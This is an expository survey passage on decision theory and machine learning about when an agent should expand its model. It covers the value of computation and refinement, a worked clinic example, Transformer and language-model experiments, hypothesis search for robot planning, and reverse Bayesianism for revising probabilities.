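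*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses the kind of confusion that Bobu and colleagues found between the laptop and the person's body. Someone who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from everything else on the table. Ngui and colleagues therefore keep the robot's movement fixed and let the person move the objects. In a test with a cup next to the laptop, none of their models could learn that only the laptop mattered when the corrections were pushes, but one learned it when the laptop was moved instead. The researchers produced these corrections themselves, so the test doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

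### What the tests miss

A straw model detects only failures that it resembles at least a little. Suppose the clinic's model also omits a disease D, which produces the same test results as A but gets worse with the treatment for A. A patient with D usually tests positive only on test 1. Jensen's measure is then −0.9 bits, which indicates a good fit. Repeating the tests or adding a catch-all predictor won't help, because D and A give every test result the same probability. The clinic could discover D only from other data, such as a record of how patients do after treatment.

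An agent's actions may also produce data that fit its wrong model. The advertiser in the previous section got exactly the average sales that the wrong model predicted, so a predictive check on sales would not have revealed the mistake. To discover it, the advertiser would need to try a campaign of a different size, even though the model gives no reason to.

These tests check only the probabilities a model gives to observations, not its options or utilities. A model can get all of these probabilities right and still leave out the best option or the worst harm. The conservationist fighting the prickly pear could predict exactly how fast the moth would clear it, but counting the cactuses would not reveal harm to native plants.

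A person correcting a robot can't always make up for this. Ngui and colleagues point out that someone who wants a cup kept away from a laptop can't express this by pushing the robot's arm when both objects are on the table. Moving the arm doesn't change the distance between them, so the robot gets no unexplained correction that could lower its confidence.

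## Deciding whether a larger model is worth its cost

An adequacy test can warn an agent that its model may not fit, but building a larger model takes time and may not change the agent's choice. Laskey and Lehner propose treating model revision as a decision in its own right. We can then define the *value of expansion* as the expected gain from deciding with the larger model instead of the working one, minus the value of the time and other resources used to build and run it.

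### The value of a calculation

This way of weighing a model resembles earlier work on how long a computer should calculate before acting. Suppose an agent already favours one act but could calculate further. The *value of the computation* is the expected utility of the act it will choose afterwards, minus the expected utility of its present favourite, minus the utility lost through delay. This value is negative when the calculation can't change the choice, because the agent loses utility by waiting and gains none.

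*A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) proves a strict version of this for an agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each step of planning reduces the agent's reward by a fixed amount. The best agent plans further only if this will change its next choice, and it stops as soon as the choice changes. Planning for later rounds is wasteful because most of the situations it might plan for will never arise. A larger model is different, since the agent may use it for many later decisions.

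Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work out when an agent should stop thinking. In one example, a perfect answer is worth 1, and the answer after t seconds is worth 1 − e<sup>−0.1t</sup>, so each second closes about a tenth of the remaining gap. Each second of delay also reduces the value by 0.04. The agent should stop when another second would add less value than the delay removes, which is after ln(0.1 ÷ 0.04) ÷ 0.1, or about 9.2 seconds. The answer is then worth 0.60, or 0.23 after subtracting the loss from delay. If the loss per second doubles, the agent should stop after 2.2 seconds, and the net value is only 0.02. If the loss is 0.1 a second or more, the agent should act at once.

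An agent can usually choose among many calculations, and the value of one may depend on which others follow it. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, simplify the problem by valuing each calculation as if it were the last one before acting. They show that this *single-step assumption* is untenable in general, but it worked well in the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that evaluated positions in the same way but used a standard search method, even though theirs examined significantly fewer positions.

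### The value of an addition to a model

Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, a 1993 paper that went online later, apply the same reasoning to models. They call any improvement to a model a refinement, whereas Steele and Stefánsson use the word only for splitting states. Poh and Horvitz distinguish three kinds:

- *Quantitative refinement* makes the probabilities or utilities more accurate.
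- *Conceptual refinement* describes states or options in more detail, or adds options.
- *Structural refinement* adds or removes variables and dependencies, for example by making the weather depend on wind speed.

In their example, a host is deciding where to hold a party. The probability of rain is 0.4.

| Location | Utility if it rains | Utility if it is sunny | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
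| Outdoors | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Indoors | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The host could act on these figures and hold the party indoors, or could first spend some time improving the model. Let μ<sub>k</sub> be the expected utility that option k will turn out to have after the refinement. The host doesn't know it yet, but may have a rough idea of the values it could take. The expected value of the refinement is

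EVR = E[the largest μ<sub>k</sub>] − the largest E[μ<sub>k</sub>]

The first term is the expected result of refining the model before choosing, and the second is the expected result of choosing now. The difference is never negative, because the host can refine the model and still keep the original choice.

Suppose the host expects a closer look at the weather to give a probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value in that range equally likely. If the probability turns out to be below about 0.39, the host should hold the party outdoors. The chance of discovering this is worth about 0.02.

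Splitting a state can also change the choice. The host may realise that an outdoor party in a drizzle would not be a complete disaster and give it a utility of 0.1. If half of all rain is drizzle, the expected utility of the outdoor party rises from 0.60 to 0.62. That makes it a better choice than the indoor party, which stays at 0.61.

The host then thinks of using the porch, which has an expected utility of 0.614 on a first guess. This is slightly worse than outdoors, but a closer look may still be worthwhile. If the porch turns out to be better than 0.62, the host can use it. Otherwise the party stays outdoors, and the host has lost only the time spent looking.

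Poh and Horvitz then subtract the cost of the refinement and the extra cost of solving a larger model. Their agent calculates this net value for every available refinement, carries out the best one, and repeats until none has a positive net value. The method relies on the single-step assumption, which they too call typically invalid, and they suggest looking two steps ahead when no single step seems worthwhile.

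Making the model smaller may also be the best change. *Dynamic Construction and Refinement of Utility-Based Categorization Models* evaluates a model by the expected value of the action it leads to, taking into account the resources needed to run it, so a more abstract model can be an improvement.

### What disease C is worth to the clinic

We can now calculate what adding disease C to the clinic's model would be worth, assuming that the usual loss of 10 for a wrong treatment also applies when a patient who has A or B is treated for C.

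If only test 1 is positive, the probability of C is about 0.2%. The expected loss of treating for A is 0.03 in the working model and 0.25 in the larger one, but treating for C would have an expected loss of almost 10. The program should treat for A whether or not its model includes C, so the gain from adding C is zero.

If both tests are positive, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. The expected losses are

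- treating for A or for B: 0.36 × 10 + 0.28 × 100 ≈ 31.5
- treating for C: 0.72 × 10 ≈ 7.2

Adding C therefore reduces the expected loss by about 24.3, from 31.5 to 7.2. The working model's figure of 5 understates the expected loss without C. Comparing the two models' own figures would make adding C seem to raise the loss from 5 to 7.2, because that comparison uses different probabilities for the two choices.

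C changes the treatment only when both tests are positive. About 6.5% of patients get this result, so adding C saves an average of about 1.6 per patient. If each run of the larger model costs 2, running it for every patient isn't worthwhile. Running it only after two positive tests is, because each run then costs 2 and gains 24.3. A larger model that isn't worth running every time can therefore still be worth having if the agent can recognize, at little cost, when the model might change its decision.

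The clinic also shows how the single-step assumption can fail. Suppose the program considers adding the hypothesis C and the treatment for C as separate steps. If it adds only the hypothesis, it learns that treating for A or B has an expected loss of 31.5, but it has no better treatment to switch to. If it adds only the treatment, the treatment seems to have a loss of 10 for everyone, so the program never uses it. Each step is worth nothing by itself, so a program that values one step at a time will reject both, even though together they are worth 24.3.

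Poh and Horvitz report that structural refinement can never be worth more than perfect information. In the clinic's working model, perfect information is worth 5 after two positive tests. The limit doesn't apply to C, because C is a state outside the model and has its own treatment.

### Estimating the gain without the larger model

These figures came from the larger model, which the program doesn't have when it decides whether to expand. The calculation is no use if the program has to build that model first. Estimating the gain another way also takes time, which brings back the regress Loui faced over when to stop deliberating.

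In a 1967 paper, Savage described a related difficulty in his own theory. If a person has to bet on a remote digit of pi, the theory requires them to be certain of the digit, because it follows from the definition of pi. This holds even if calculating the digit would cost more than they could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

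The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, proposing that a statement counts as possible for a person as long as the person doesn't know it to be false, even if logic rules it out. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can then give each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 without being irrational. Calculating the digit is then like running an experiment. If a correct guess wins one dollar, the calculation raises the chance of winning from 10% to 100%, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 90 cents.

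Hacking's proposal answers Savage's puzzle well, but it only partly answers the question about models. The person betting on pi can list all ten possible results of the calculation, while the clinic's program can't list the diseases it might discover. The proposal also doesn't stop the regress, because working out the figure of 90 cents takes some thought too.

Godara and Alemán point out that deciding optimally what to compute is always at least as hard as solving the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that this decision is computationally hard in three basic settings, which most real systems would have to include as special cases.

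A practical agent therefore needs to stop the regress somewhere. Horvitz and Breese stop it with a formula for the best stopping time, which the agent uses without first considering whether to. In the example above, applying the formula takes a fixed 0.01 seconds, which they add to the total cost. This approach works if the agent already knows how quickly its answers improve and how much harm delay does. Someone has to measure both in advance, but the agent can then reuse the measurements for many decisions.

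Poh and Horvitz similarly propose that automated systems collect statistics on how much different refinements to a model tend to help. They suspect that experienced analysts already have a good sense of this. As a hypothetical example, if the clinic's records showed that one in five alarms led to a change of treatment after a full review, and that each change saved 50 on average, the expected gain from a review would be 10. The program can calculate this without identifying the missing disease. Poh and Horvitz had not yet tested their method on real decisions, and it assumes that the next failure will be similar to past ones.

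The estimate can often be very rough. Let w be the probability that a patient with two positive tests has an unlisted disease as dangerous as C, and assume that expansion would find it and its treatment. The gain from expanding is

[5 × (1 − w) + 100 × w] − 10 × (1 − w) = 105w − 5

If expansion costs 2, it is worthwhile when w is above about 7%. The correct figure is 28%, so the program can underestimate w by a factor of four and still make the right decision. It can also badly misjudge the harm and still decide correctly, because with w at 28%, expansion is worthwhile unless the loss from treating the unlisted disease as A or B is below about 20.

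When the gain from a larger model is close to the value of the resources it uses, a small error can lead to the wrong decision, but the mistake matters little. If the larger model would gain 3 and use resources worth 2, a program that rejects it loses only 1. This argument is weaker for rare disasters. If a missing hypothesis would mean a loss of 100,000 and its probability could be anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand, the expected loss could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100, so a rough estimate gives little guidance.

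### When more evidence is not enough

Li and colleagues tested these ideas in an artificial world simple enough for a computer to calculate the value of expansion. Each input is a number from 1 to 16, and its label is 0 or 1. The learner starts with *threshold rules*, which give label 1 to every input from a certain number upwards. A richer family adds *interval rules*, which give label 1 only to inputs between a lower and an upper end. Random errors flip 8% of the labels in every episode. There are four kinds of episode, each with its own source of failure:

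| Source of failure | Share of episodes | What produces the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40% | A threshold rule, so only the random errors disagree with it |
| Exception | 20% | A threshold rule, but one or two inputs always have the opposite label |
| Drift | 15% | A threshold that moves once during the episode |
| New structure | 25% | An interval rule |

The learner's current model already allows for drift, so the learner needs the richer family only for an interval. A learner that knows only thresholds sees an interval as a threshold with exceptions at the top of the range.

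In each round, the learner states how probable each label is, and its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that appears. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, and a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. The unit is the *nat*. The learner knows how many rounds are left and what each action costs in nats. It has four options:

- It can keep its current model.
- It can *patch* an input, which means predicting that input's label only from the labels it has already seen there.
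- It can expand, which switches on a Bayesian predictor that considers all four kinds of episode.
- It can wait for the next label before choosing among the other three. (Li and colleagues call this deferring, but it doesn't involve a person.)

A simple rule compares expanding now with never expanding. Let p be the probability that the learner needs the richer family and H the number of rounds left. If it needs the richer family, expanding gains Δ per round, and if it doesn't, expanding loses δ per round. Expansion at a price c is worthwhile if

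H × [p × Δ − (1 − p) × δ] > c

or equivalently if

p > (c/H + δ) ÷ (Δ + δ)

The penalty for expanding, c, affects the decision only through c/H, the penalty per remaining round. In a constructed example, expanding carries a one-time penalty of 4, then gains 0.5 per round if the learner needs the richer family and loses 0.05 per round if it doesn't. With 40 rounds left, the learner should expand if p, the probability that it needs the richer family, is above 27%. With ten rounds left, p must be above 82%. With five rounds left, the learner shouldn't expand even if it is certain that it needs the richer family.

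The clinic can use the same rule to decide whether to add C permanently. If adding C costs 500 once and saves about 1.6 per patient, the clinic recovers the cost after about 320 patients. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that a disease like C exists, it needs about 640 patients, ignoring any harm from expanding the model unnecessarily. A clinic that is about to close will see too few patients to recover the cost, so it shouldn't add C even if its evidence is strong.

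### One history with several best actions

In one history that Li and colleagues examine, a threshold at 4 fits all 16 observations except two at input 15, which both had label 0 instead of 1. The posterior probability is 71% for an interval rule and 21% for an exception. For input 16, which the learner has never seen, an interval from 4 to 14 predicts label 0, whereas an exception at 15 predicts label 1.

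Suppose 30 rounds are left, expansion costs 4, a patch costs 0.5 and waiting costs 0.1. The learner also knows that the next input will be 16. The expected scores, after subtracting these costs, are:

| Action | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keep the current model | −15.62 |
| Patch input 15 | −12.86 |
| Expand | −13.32 |
| Wait for the label of input 16 | −12.53 |

The learner should wait, because the next label will help show which explanation is right. If it had to act immediately, it should patch input 15. An interval rule is more than three times as probable as an exception, but it adds too little to justify enlarging the model.

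If the next input is 2 instead, both explanations predict the same label, so the learner would learn nothing by waiting. Its best action is to expand its model at once.

The best action also depends on the price of expansion and the number of rounds left. When the next input is 16, raising the price from 0.5 to 16 changes the best action from expanding to waiting and then to patching. Raising the number of rounds left from 5 to 40 changes it from patching to waiting. The evidence is the same in all these cases, so a learner that decides from the evidence alone must get some of them wrong.

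### Patching one case or expanding the model

A patch and an interval rule can explain the same anomalies, but a patch works for only one input, while the interval rule also makes predictions for inputs the learner hasn't seen. Let n be the number of inputs that the interval rule predicts correctly and no patch covers, and let g be the average loss per round from each of them. Once the learner is confident of the interval rule, expanding is better than patching if

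n × g × H > the price of expansion − the price of a patch

One anomaly that recurs at the top of the range makes an interval rule more probable than an exception, but this justifies expansion only if its penalty is small. With 20 rounds left and an uninformative next input, two anomalous inputs justify expansion if its penalty is at most about 4 nats larger than a patch's. With five anomalous inputs, that limit rises to about 11 nats.

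Additional anomalies matter mainly because they suggest that the rule covers more inputs. Li and colleagues show this by comparing histories that each have two anomalous inputs, one at each end of a region, and no observations between them. As the region grows from two inputs to five, the largest extra penalty at which the larger model is still worth using rises from 0.14 to 0.68 nats per round.

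They also compared three histories in a second artificial world, where labels have 16 possible values. The labels deviated from the current family by the same total amount in each history, but the best action differed. The learner should patch a deviation that recurs at a single input, and expand the model if the deviations follow a common pattern. It should ignore one large deviation that doesn't recur, even though that was the most surprising observation of all.

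In the clinic, a patch would be an instruction to treat for C whenever both tests are positive. It would give the whole gain of 24.3, because no other test result requires a change in treatment. A full model of C is worth more than the patch only if it helps with something else, such as interpreting a third test.

When the penalty for expanding its model is very small, a learner can be justified in expanding without seeing an anomaly. The larger predictor includes all the threshold rules, so the learner loses only the penalty. At a penalty of 0.0125 nats per round, the researchers' reference policy, which is close to the best possible, expands in 98% of the episodes that contain only noise. At 0.1 nats per round it expands in 7% of them, and at 0.4 in none.

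The learner also doesn't need to know which interval rule is right before it expands. In one experiment, the reference policy typically expanded 13 to 17 rounds before any single interval rule had more than half of the probability assigned to interval rules. Giving it more interval rules didn't make it expand later, although it sometimes took longer to identify the right one.

### Trained networks and fixed triggers

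Li and colleagues trained small *Transformers*, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to make these decisions. Some learned by imitating the reference policy. Others learned only from their scores, without ever seeing the right action. The researchers compared them with simpler policies over 120 combinations of prices and episode lengths:

| Policy | Average loss per episode compared with the reference policy, in nats |
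|---|---|
| Small Transformers | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Best policy that only counts anomalies | 0.24 |
| Trigger on structural evidence, with a new threshold for each combination | 0.42 |
| Trigger on structural evidence, with one fixed threshold | 1.19 |
| Never revising the model | 1.29 |
| Trigger on surprise, with one fixed threshold | 2.31 |

Structural evidence is the comparison with a catch-all predictor described in the previous section. A trigger that used this evidence with one fixed threshold did little better than never revising the model. A fixed threshold is right for only one price per round. The trigger based on surprise did worse than never revising the model, because it often expanded the model in response to random errors.

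The policy that counts anomalies matters for the regress because it never considers interval rules while making a decision. It records only things like how many inputs have had anomalies and whether the anomalies recurred, yet it captures about four-fifths of what the reference policy gains from revising its model. So an agent can estimate the value of expansion fairly well without running the larger model. But the researchers set the policy up in advance by simulating 200,000 episodes for each episode length, and these included interval rules. The method therefore needs someone who already knows what kinds of failure to expect.

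The Transformers had weaknesses too. Those that learned only from their scores patched without expanding in 9% of the episodes with exceptions, compared with 41% for the reference policy. None of them learned to wait reliably. At prices outside their training range, the price affected their decisions only about half as much as it should have.

In a separate experiment, the researchers took small Transformers that only predicted labels and trained them further on episodes without interval rules. The networks then behaved as if the prior probability of an interval rule had fallen from 25% to less than one in ten million. They recognised interval rules about seven rounds later than before, as Bayes' rule implies for such a low prior. An agent may therefore be slow to adopt a larger model because it has learned that it rarely needs one, rather than because it penalises expansion too heavily.

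### Language models with and without reasoning

The researchers also tested language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Qwen 3 families. They gave each model a written description of the game, the observations, the prices, the number of rounds left and the next input, then measured the probability it assigned to each of the four actions as its answer.

When the models answered without reasoning first, they made nearly the same decision whatever the history was. In the OLMo 3 Instruct models, for example, the probability of expanding differed by at most one percentage point between the four kinds of episode. Using the prompt to point out the failures didn't help.

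The anomalies did affect the models' predictions. When the researchers asked the models to predict labels instead of choosing an action, their predictions moved towards those of the interval rule in 53% to 65% of the cases where the reference policy would expand. But for ten of the thirteen models in this comparison, expanding was never the most probable action in those cases. The shift doesn't prove that the models had represented the possibility of an interval, because their predictions also changed at other inputs, as if the threshold had moved.

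The researchers then told the thirteen models the expected gain per round from expanding. All of them became more likely to expand as the gain rose. But in eleven of them, the price of expanding and the number of rounds left had little or no effect on the decision, so these models were in effect comparing the gain with a fixed threshold.

This changed when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Three models that did so weighed the gain against the price and the remaining rounds in roughly the right proportions. On a scale where 1 is the ideal response, they scored between 0.85 and 1.12 for the price relative to the gain, and between 0.74 and 1.24 for the number of rounds left.

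When the researchers didn't state the gain, reasoning helped much less. Only Qwen 3 8B could finish its reasoning within the length limit. Its probability of expanding was at most six percentage points higher for an interval rule than for a comparable threshold rule, and the model didn't respond properly to the price. In a test without reasoning, describing all four kinds of episode in the prompt raised this model's probability of expanding from 1.5% to 71%, but the increase was just as large when a threshold rule was correct.

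The models that reasoned could decide whether a gain was worth its price when they were told the gain. Only one finished without being told, and it did not work out the gain from the observations. This second finding is less certain because it comes from a single small model, whereas three models showed the first. It may not hold for the much larger models that companies now use as agents. Li and colleagues also tried models with 32 billion parameters, but without reasoning, these still failed to distinguish the four kinds of episode in their decisions and only partly took a stated gain into account.

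The researchers acknowledge that their world is deliberately small, with 16 inputs, two labels and one richer family. Their learners know the price and the number of rounds left, which a real agent would have to estimate. Expanding to the richer family switched on a predictor that already contained the interval rules, so the experiments don't show whether a learner could have come up with those rules itself.

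## Finding new hypotheses and giving them probability

Once an agent has decided that a larger model is worthwhile, it has to find one. Li and colleagues prepared the right addition for their learners in advance, but in most real problems the agent has to come up with a new hypothesis itself and then decide how probable it is.

### Searching with two models at a time

In *The Bounded Bayesian*, Laskey describes a search for an agent that makes a series of forecasts and learns after each one what actually happened. The agent can choose from many models but can hold only two at once. In each round, it

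1. makes a forecast with its current model
2. draws a rival model at random, by a method that gives every model some chance
3. multiplies each model's prior by the likelihood of all the data so far
4. keeps the model with the larger product and drops the other.

The third step ranks the two models by posterior probability. It doesn't require a sum over all the models, because that sum is the same for both and cancels.

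Laskey proves that, under three conditions, the forecasts of the search's current model converge with probability one to those of the true process. The number of models must be finite (though each may have parameters that the agent estimates as it goes), one of them must be the true process, and the search must draw every model infinitely often. This happens because each model's posterior probability converges. From some round on, the models with the highest limiting probability stay more probable than the rest. The next time the search draws one of them, the agent adopts it and never replaces it with a model outside that group.

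If none of the models is true, the search typically ends with the model that has the best average log score, which is the closest to the truth in Berk's sense. For the fair coin in Esponda and Pouzo's example, the search would therefore end with the model that gives heads a probability of 0.6.

Laskey notes that the search can resemble Thomas Kuhn's account of the history of science. If the agent mostly draws rivals similar to its current model, it makes small improvements for a long time and puts up with anomalies. Then it happens to draw a very different model that explains the anomalies, adopts it, and starts making small improvements to it. A hypothesis made up just to fit the anomalies will usually fail because its prior is too low.

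### Why the theorem promises little in the short run

Drawing every model infinitely often is a weak requirement. In a constructed example, the search draws the right model with probability 0.01 in the first round, 0.01/2 in the second, 0.01/3 in the third, and so on, independently each time. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the search will draw the right model infinitely often and the theorem applies. Yet the chance that it has drawn the right model even once after a million rounds is only about 13%.

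An agent may also draw the right model and still need a lot of data before that model becomes the more probable one. Suppose the clinic's program draws the model that includes disease C, and this model's prior probability is a hundredth of the current model's. An average patient's test results favour the larger model by a factor of only about 1.003, so it will take around 1,600 patients for the larger model to become more probable than the smaller one.

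Laskey therefore says that good short-run forecasts depend on good diagnostics, which use the current model's failures to suggest what to try next. In the clinic, if more patients test positive on both tests than the model predicts, the program should first try models with a disease that makes both tests positive.

The agent also has to remember all the past data, because it must work out how well each new rival would have predicted them. This isn't a problem if the models belong to different people, since each adviser can keep a running score and the agent can interview them one at a time. For an agent working alone, Laskey gives a second version of the search, which compares the two models only on data that arrive during a fixed-length trial period after the agent draws the rival.

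This version does not converge, because a good model can always score badly in a trial by chance. Suppose the clinic's program already has the correct model, and the rival is the old model without C, with an equal prior. In a trial of 100 patients, there is about a 37% chance that the old model scores better and the program goes back to it. The chance falls to about 12% with 1,000 patients and about 0.5% with 5,000. But with longer trials, an agent that starts with a bad model also keeps it for longer. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them, which she expected to restore convergence but did not prove. If the environment changes slowly, so no model stays correct, the forgetful version may do better than the one with complete memory.

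### A robot that tests its guesses

Laskey takes the set of models as given. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the candidates. Its system, HUME, controls a household robot that starts with a map of the rooms and furniture and a description of what its actions do. The robot then gets an instruction such as "deliver a zero-sugar drink to the table", but doesn't know where the drinks are or which contain sugar.

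HUME translates the instruction into a formal goal and compares it with what the robot knows. The language model (GPT-4.1 in the experiments) then proposes hypotheses about the missing information. A hypothesis can be that an object is in a certain place, that it has a certain attribute, or that an action has a certain effect. Each comes with a condition that must hold before the robot can test it. For example, the robot can check for a drink in the fridge only when it is at the fridge and the door is open, and it can read the label only while holding the can.

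A conventional planner then looks for a series of actions that would reach the goal if the hypotheses were true. It heavily penalizes any action that relies on an untested hypothesis, so the plan normally tests the hypothesis first. If a test fails, HUME records the failure, gets new hypotheses and plans again. In the drinks task, the robot guessed that the can in the fridge was sugar-free, picked it up, found that it wasn't, and then found the right one on the kitchen island. Another robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds. It guessed that a button added ten seconds, saw that it added five, and corrected its plan.

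The researchers compared three ways of handling missing knowledge, each with the conventional planner and with a language model doing the planning. The table gives the share of successful runs:

| Test | Planner | No expansion | Guesses treated as facts | Guesses tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks and appliances | Conventional | 0% | 42% | 87% |
| | Language model | 28% | 36% | 69% |
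| Simulated houses | Conventional | 0% | 65% | 82% |
| | Language model | 31% | 49% | 57% |
| Real home | Conventional | 0% | 27% | 93% |
| | Language model | 27% | 27% | 87% |

In the real home, most of the benefit came from testing the guesses. The tasks were designed to make testing matter, since there were several similar cans, mugs and remote controls and only one was right. Each figure for the real home comes from only 15 runs, and the two planners differ by a single run. But testing clearly mattered in all three settings.

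HUME keeps the expansion small by considering only what the task needs. In the tests with blocks, the language model had to propose exactly one hypothesis for each missing effect. The system records failed guesses so that it doesn't repeat them, and it stops after a fixed number of attempts. It also plans for one set of guesses at a time. With five possible actions at each of four steps, and two unknown facts with three possible values each, considering every combination at every step would produce (5 × 9)<sup>4</sup>, or about 4.1 million, cases. Planning separately for each of the nine combinations of values produces at most 9 × 5<sup>4</sup> = 5,625 cases.

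These limits ensure that HUME always stops, but it may not find the answer. HUME plans as if the task is possible and its tests will succeed, which is dangerous if a test can't be undone. Xiao and colleagues give the example of going through an unknown door that can't be opened from the other side. Tests can also give wrong results. In one run, the robot mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger and heated it.

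A more basic limitation is that the new concepts come from the instruction. The robot looks for a sugar-free drink because someone asked for one. The clinic's program has no such instruction, and its goal of treating patients correctly doesn't include the concept of a third disease.

HUME treats each hypothesis as true, false or unknown, because Xiao and colleagues don't trust language models to give reliable probabilities. *Tru-POMDP*, a 2025 system for rearranging objects in kitchens, does use probabilities. A language model proposes possible states of the kitchen and goals the person might have, and the planner updates its beliefs about them by Bayes' rule. Tru-POMDP significantly outperformed planners that relied more heavily on language models. Probabilities can therefore be useful even if the initial ones are rough.

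### Learning new terms from an expert

An agent can also get new concepts from a person. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) give the example of a barley farmer who knows about seeds and fertiliser but has never heard of fungus. One year, much of the crop is deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer now has to add a new cause, a new option and a new kind of loss to the model, and would have had little chance of discovering any of them by planting more barley.

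Their agent learns from messages and from repeated trials, in which it observes the conditions, acts, and sees the outcome and the reward. The reward depends only on the outcome, so if two trials match on everything the agent can observe but have different rewards, the agent can tell that its model is missing something. This test works only if the rewards contain no noise, but then it never gives a false alarm, unlike the adequacy tests for the clinic.

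The agent then asks the expert a question, such as "Other than yield and protein, what else do I care about?", and the expert might answer "bad publicity". It also asks when two pieces of advice seem to contradict each other, or when it can't work out what a variable affects. Sometimes the expert gives advice unprompted, for example that pesticide would have been better than fertiliser, which makes the agent aware of pesticide as a new option.

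Two rules limit how many causal structures the agent has to consider. Each message from the expert can contain at most one new term, because the number of possible structures grows extremely fast with the number of new variables. Even in a model with 21 variables, a single variable has about a million possible sets of direct causes, so the agent also drops any set whose posterior probability is less than a thousandth of the best set's, and doesn't consider larger sets that include it.

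The researchers tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems with 21 yes-or-no variables and rewards between 0 and 50. The agent started with only two of the variables and received 3,000 pieces of evidence, a mix of trials and messages. The table shows how much less reward per decision the final policies earned than the best possible policy, averaged over 100 simulations. The two columns show results for the problems on which the standard agent did best and worst.

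| Agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never expands its model | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Standard agent | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Discards what it has learned whenever it meets a new term | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Doesn't drop unlikely structures | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The agent that kept every structure ran out of time or memory in at least 70% of its simulations. The agent that knew all the variables from the start made the best decisions but often took three to eight times as long to run as the standard agent. Starting small and adding terms one at a time took less computation, partly because the agent had already ruled out many structures before it added each new term.

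The expert in these experiments was a program that knew the whole problem, never made a mistake and used a formal language. Innes and colleagues also assume that the agent can recognise a new thing as soon as it hears the word for that thing, whereas a farmer who first hears the word "fungus" still has to learn what one looks like.

### Making room on the list

Suppose the clinic's program has learned of disease C from a specialist or a language model. Bayes' rule can't raise C's probability from zero, so the program needs a new prior that moves some probability from A and B to C.

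The best-known rule for adjusting probabilities when an agent becomes aware of a new event is *reverse Bayesianism*, from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Schipper (2022) explains in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* that the probabilities of the events the agent already knew about keep their ratios. If events A and B each have a probability of 0.5 and a new event C gets 0.02, A and B each fall to 0.49. If A and B start at 0.6 and 0.4, they fall to 0.588 and 0.392.

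The name fits because ordinary conditioning does the opposite. If the clinic later ruled out C, it would divide the remaining probabilities by 0.98, and A and B would return to 0.5 each.

The rule doesn't determine how much probability C should get, so the 0.02 has to come from another source, such as a specialist's records. If the program has already seen two positive tests, it should go back to the prior, add C there, and apply Bayes' rule to the tests again. This gives the earlier figures of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. If it instead gave C 2% of the current total, it would end up with 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, ignoring how well C explains the result.

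Innes and colleagues use much the same rule for causal structures. Suppose their agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that yield depends on rain alone and 0.3 to the hypothesis that it depends on rain and soil. When the agent hears about fungus, it moves a tenth of each hypothesis's probability to a version that includes fungus. The old hypotheses now have 0.54 and 0.27, and the new ones have 0.06 and 0.03, so each pair keeps the original two-to-one ratio.

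In their experiments, the agent that did this lost much less reward than the one that discarded what it had learned. This is good evidence against starting over every time the model grows. It doesn't show that the ratios should always stay the same, because the researchers didn't test an agent that changed them for a good reason.

### Deriving the rule from choices

*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) derives a version of the rule from six axioms about choice. The agent has a separate list of states and outcomes for each *context*, which may be a point in time or a way of describing the problem. The axioms adapt Savage's to this setting and reduce to his if the agent's awareness never changes.

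The first axiom requires the agent to rank its options completely and consistently in every context. Another adapts Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which a preference between two options depends only on the states where their outcomes differ. Bets illustrate how such a principle leads to fixed ratios. Suppose the clinic's owner is indifferent between winning a prize if a patient has A and winning the same prize if the patient has B. Then the owner learns about C. Both bets pay nothing if the patient has C, so C gives the owner no reason to prefer either bet. If the owner remains indifferent, A and B must still be equally probable.

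Dietrich proves that an agent who satisfies the axioms maximises expected utility in every context and revises its numbers by three rules:

- The utilities of outcomes that stay on the list change only in their scale and zero point.
- The probabilities of events that stay on the list all change by the same factor.
- Enough probabilities never change at all, because they represent objective risks.

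The second rule corresponds to reverse Bayesianism. The first rule is needed because new outcomes can change the utility scale. Suppose the clinic rates outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so losses of 10, 4 and 0 have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. After it learns that a loss of 100 is possible, the same three outcomes have utilities of 0.9, 0.96 and 1. Each new utility is 0.9 plus a tenth of the old one, so no choice between the old outcomes changes.

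The rules allow an agent to be inconsistent when it splits a state. In Dietrich's example, someone considers a war between two countries likely. After dividing it into an attack by the first country and an attack by the second, they find each attack unlikely, and war now seems unlikely too. Preventing this requires the stronger condition that an event has the same probability however the agent describes it. An agent that adds detail to its model should probably accept that condition, because splitting a state is no reason to change its total probability. The condition doesn't determine how to treat C, because C was not part of any earlier state.

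### When the discovery is itself evidence

The philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticized reverse Bayesianism, arguing that becoming aware of something can itself be evidence about the old hypotheses. In that case, the ratios between those hypotheses' probabilities should change.

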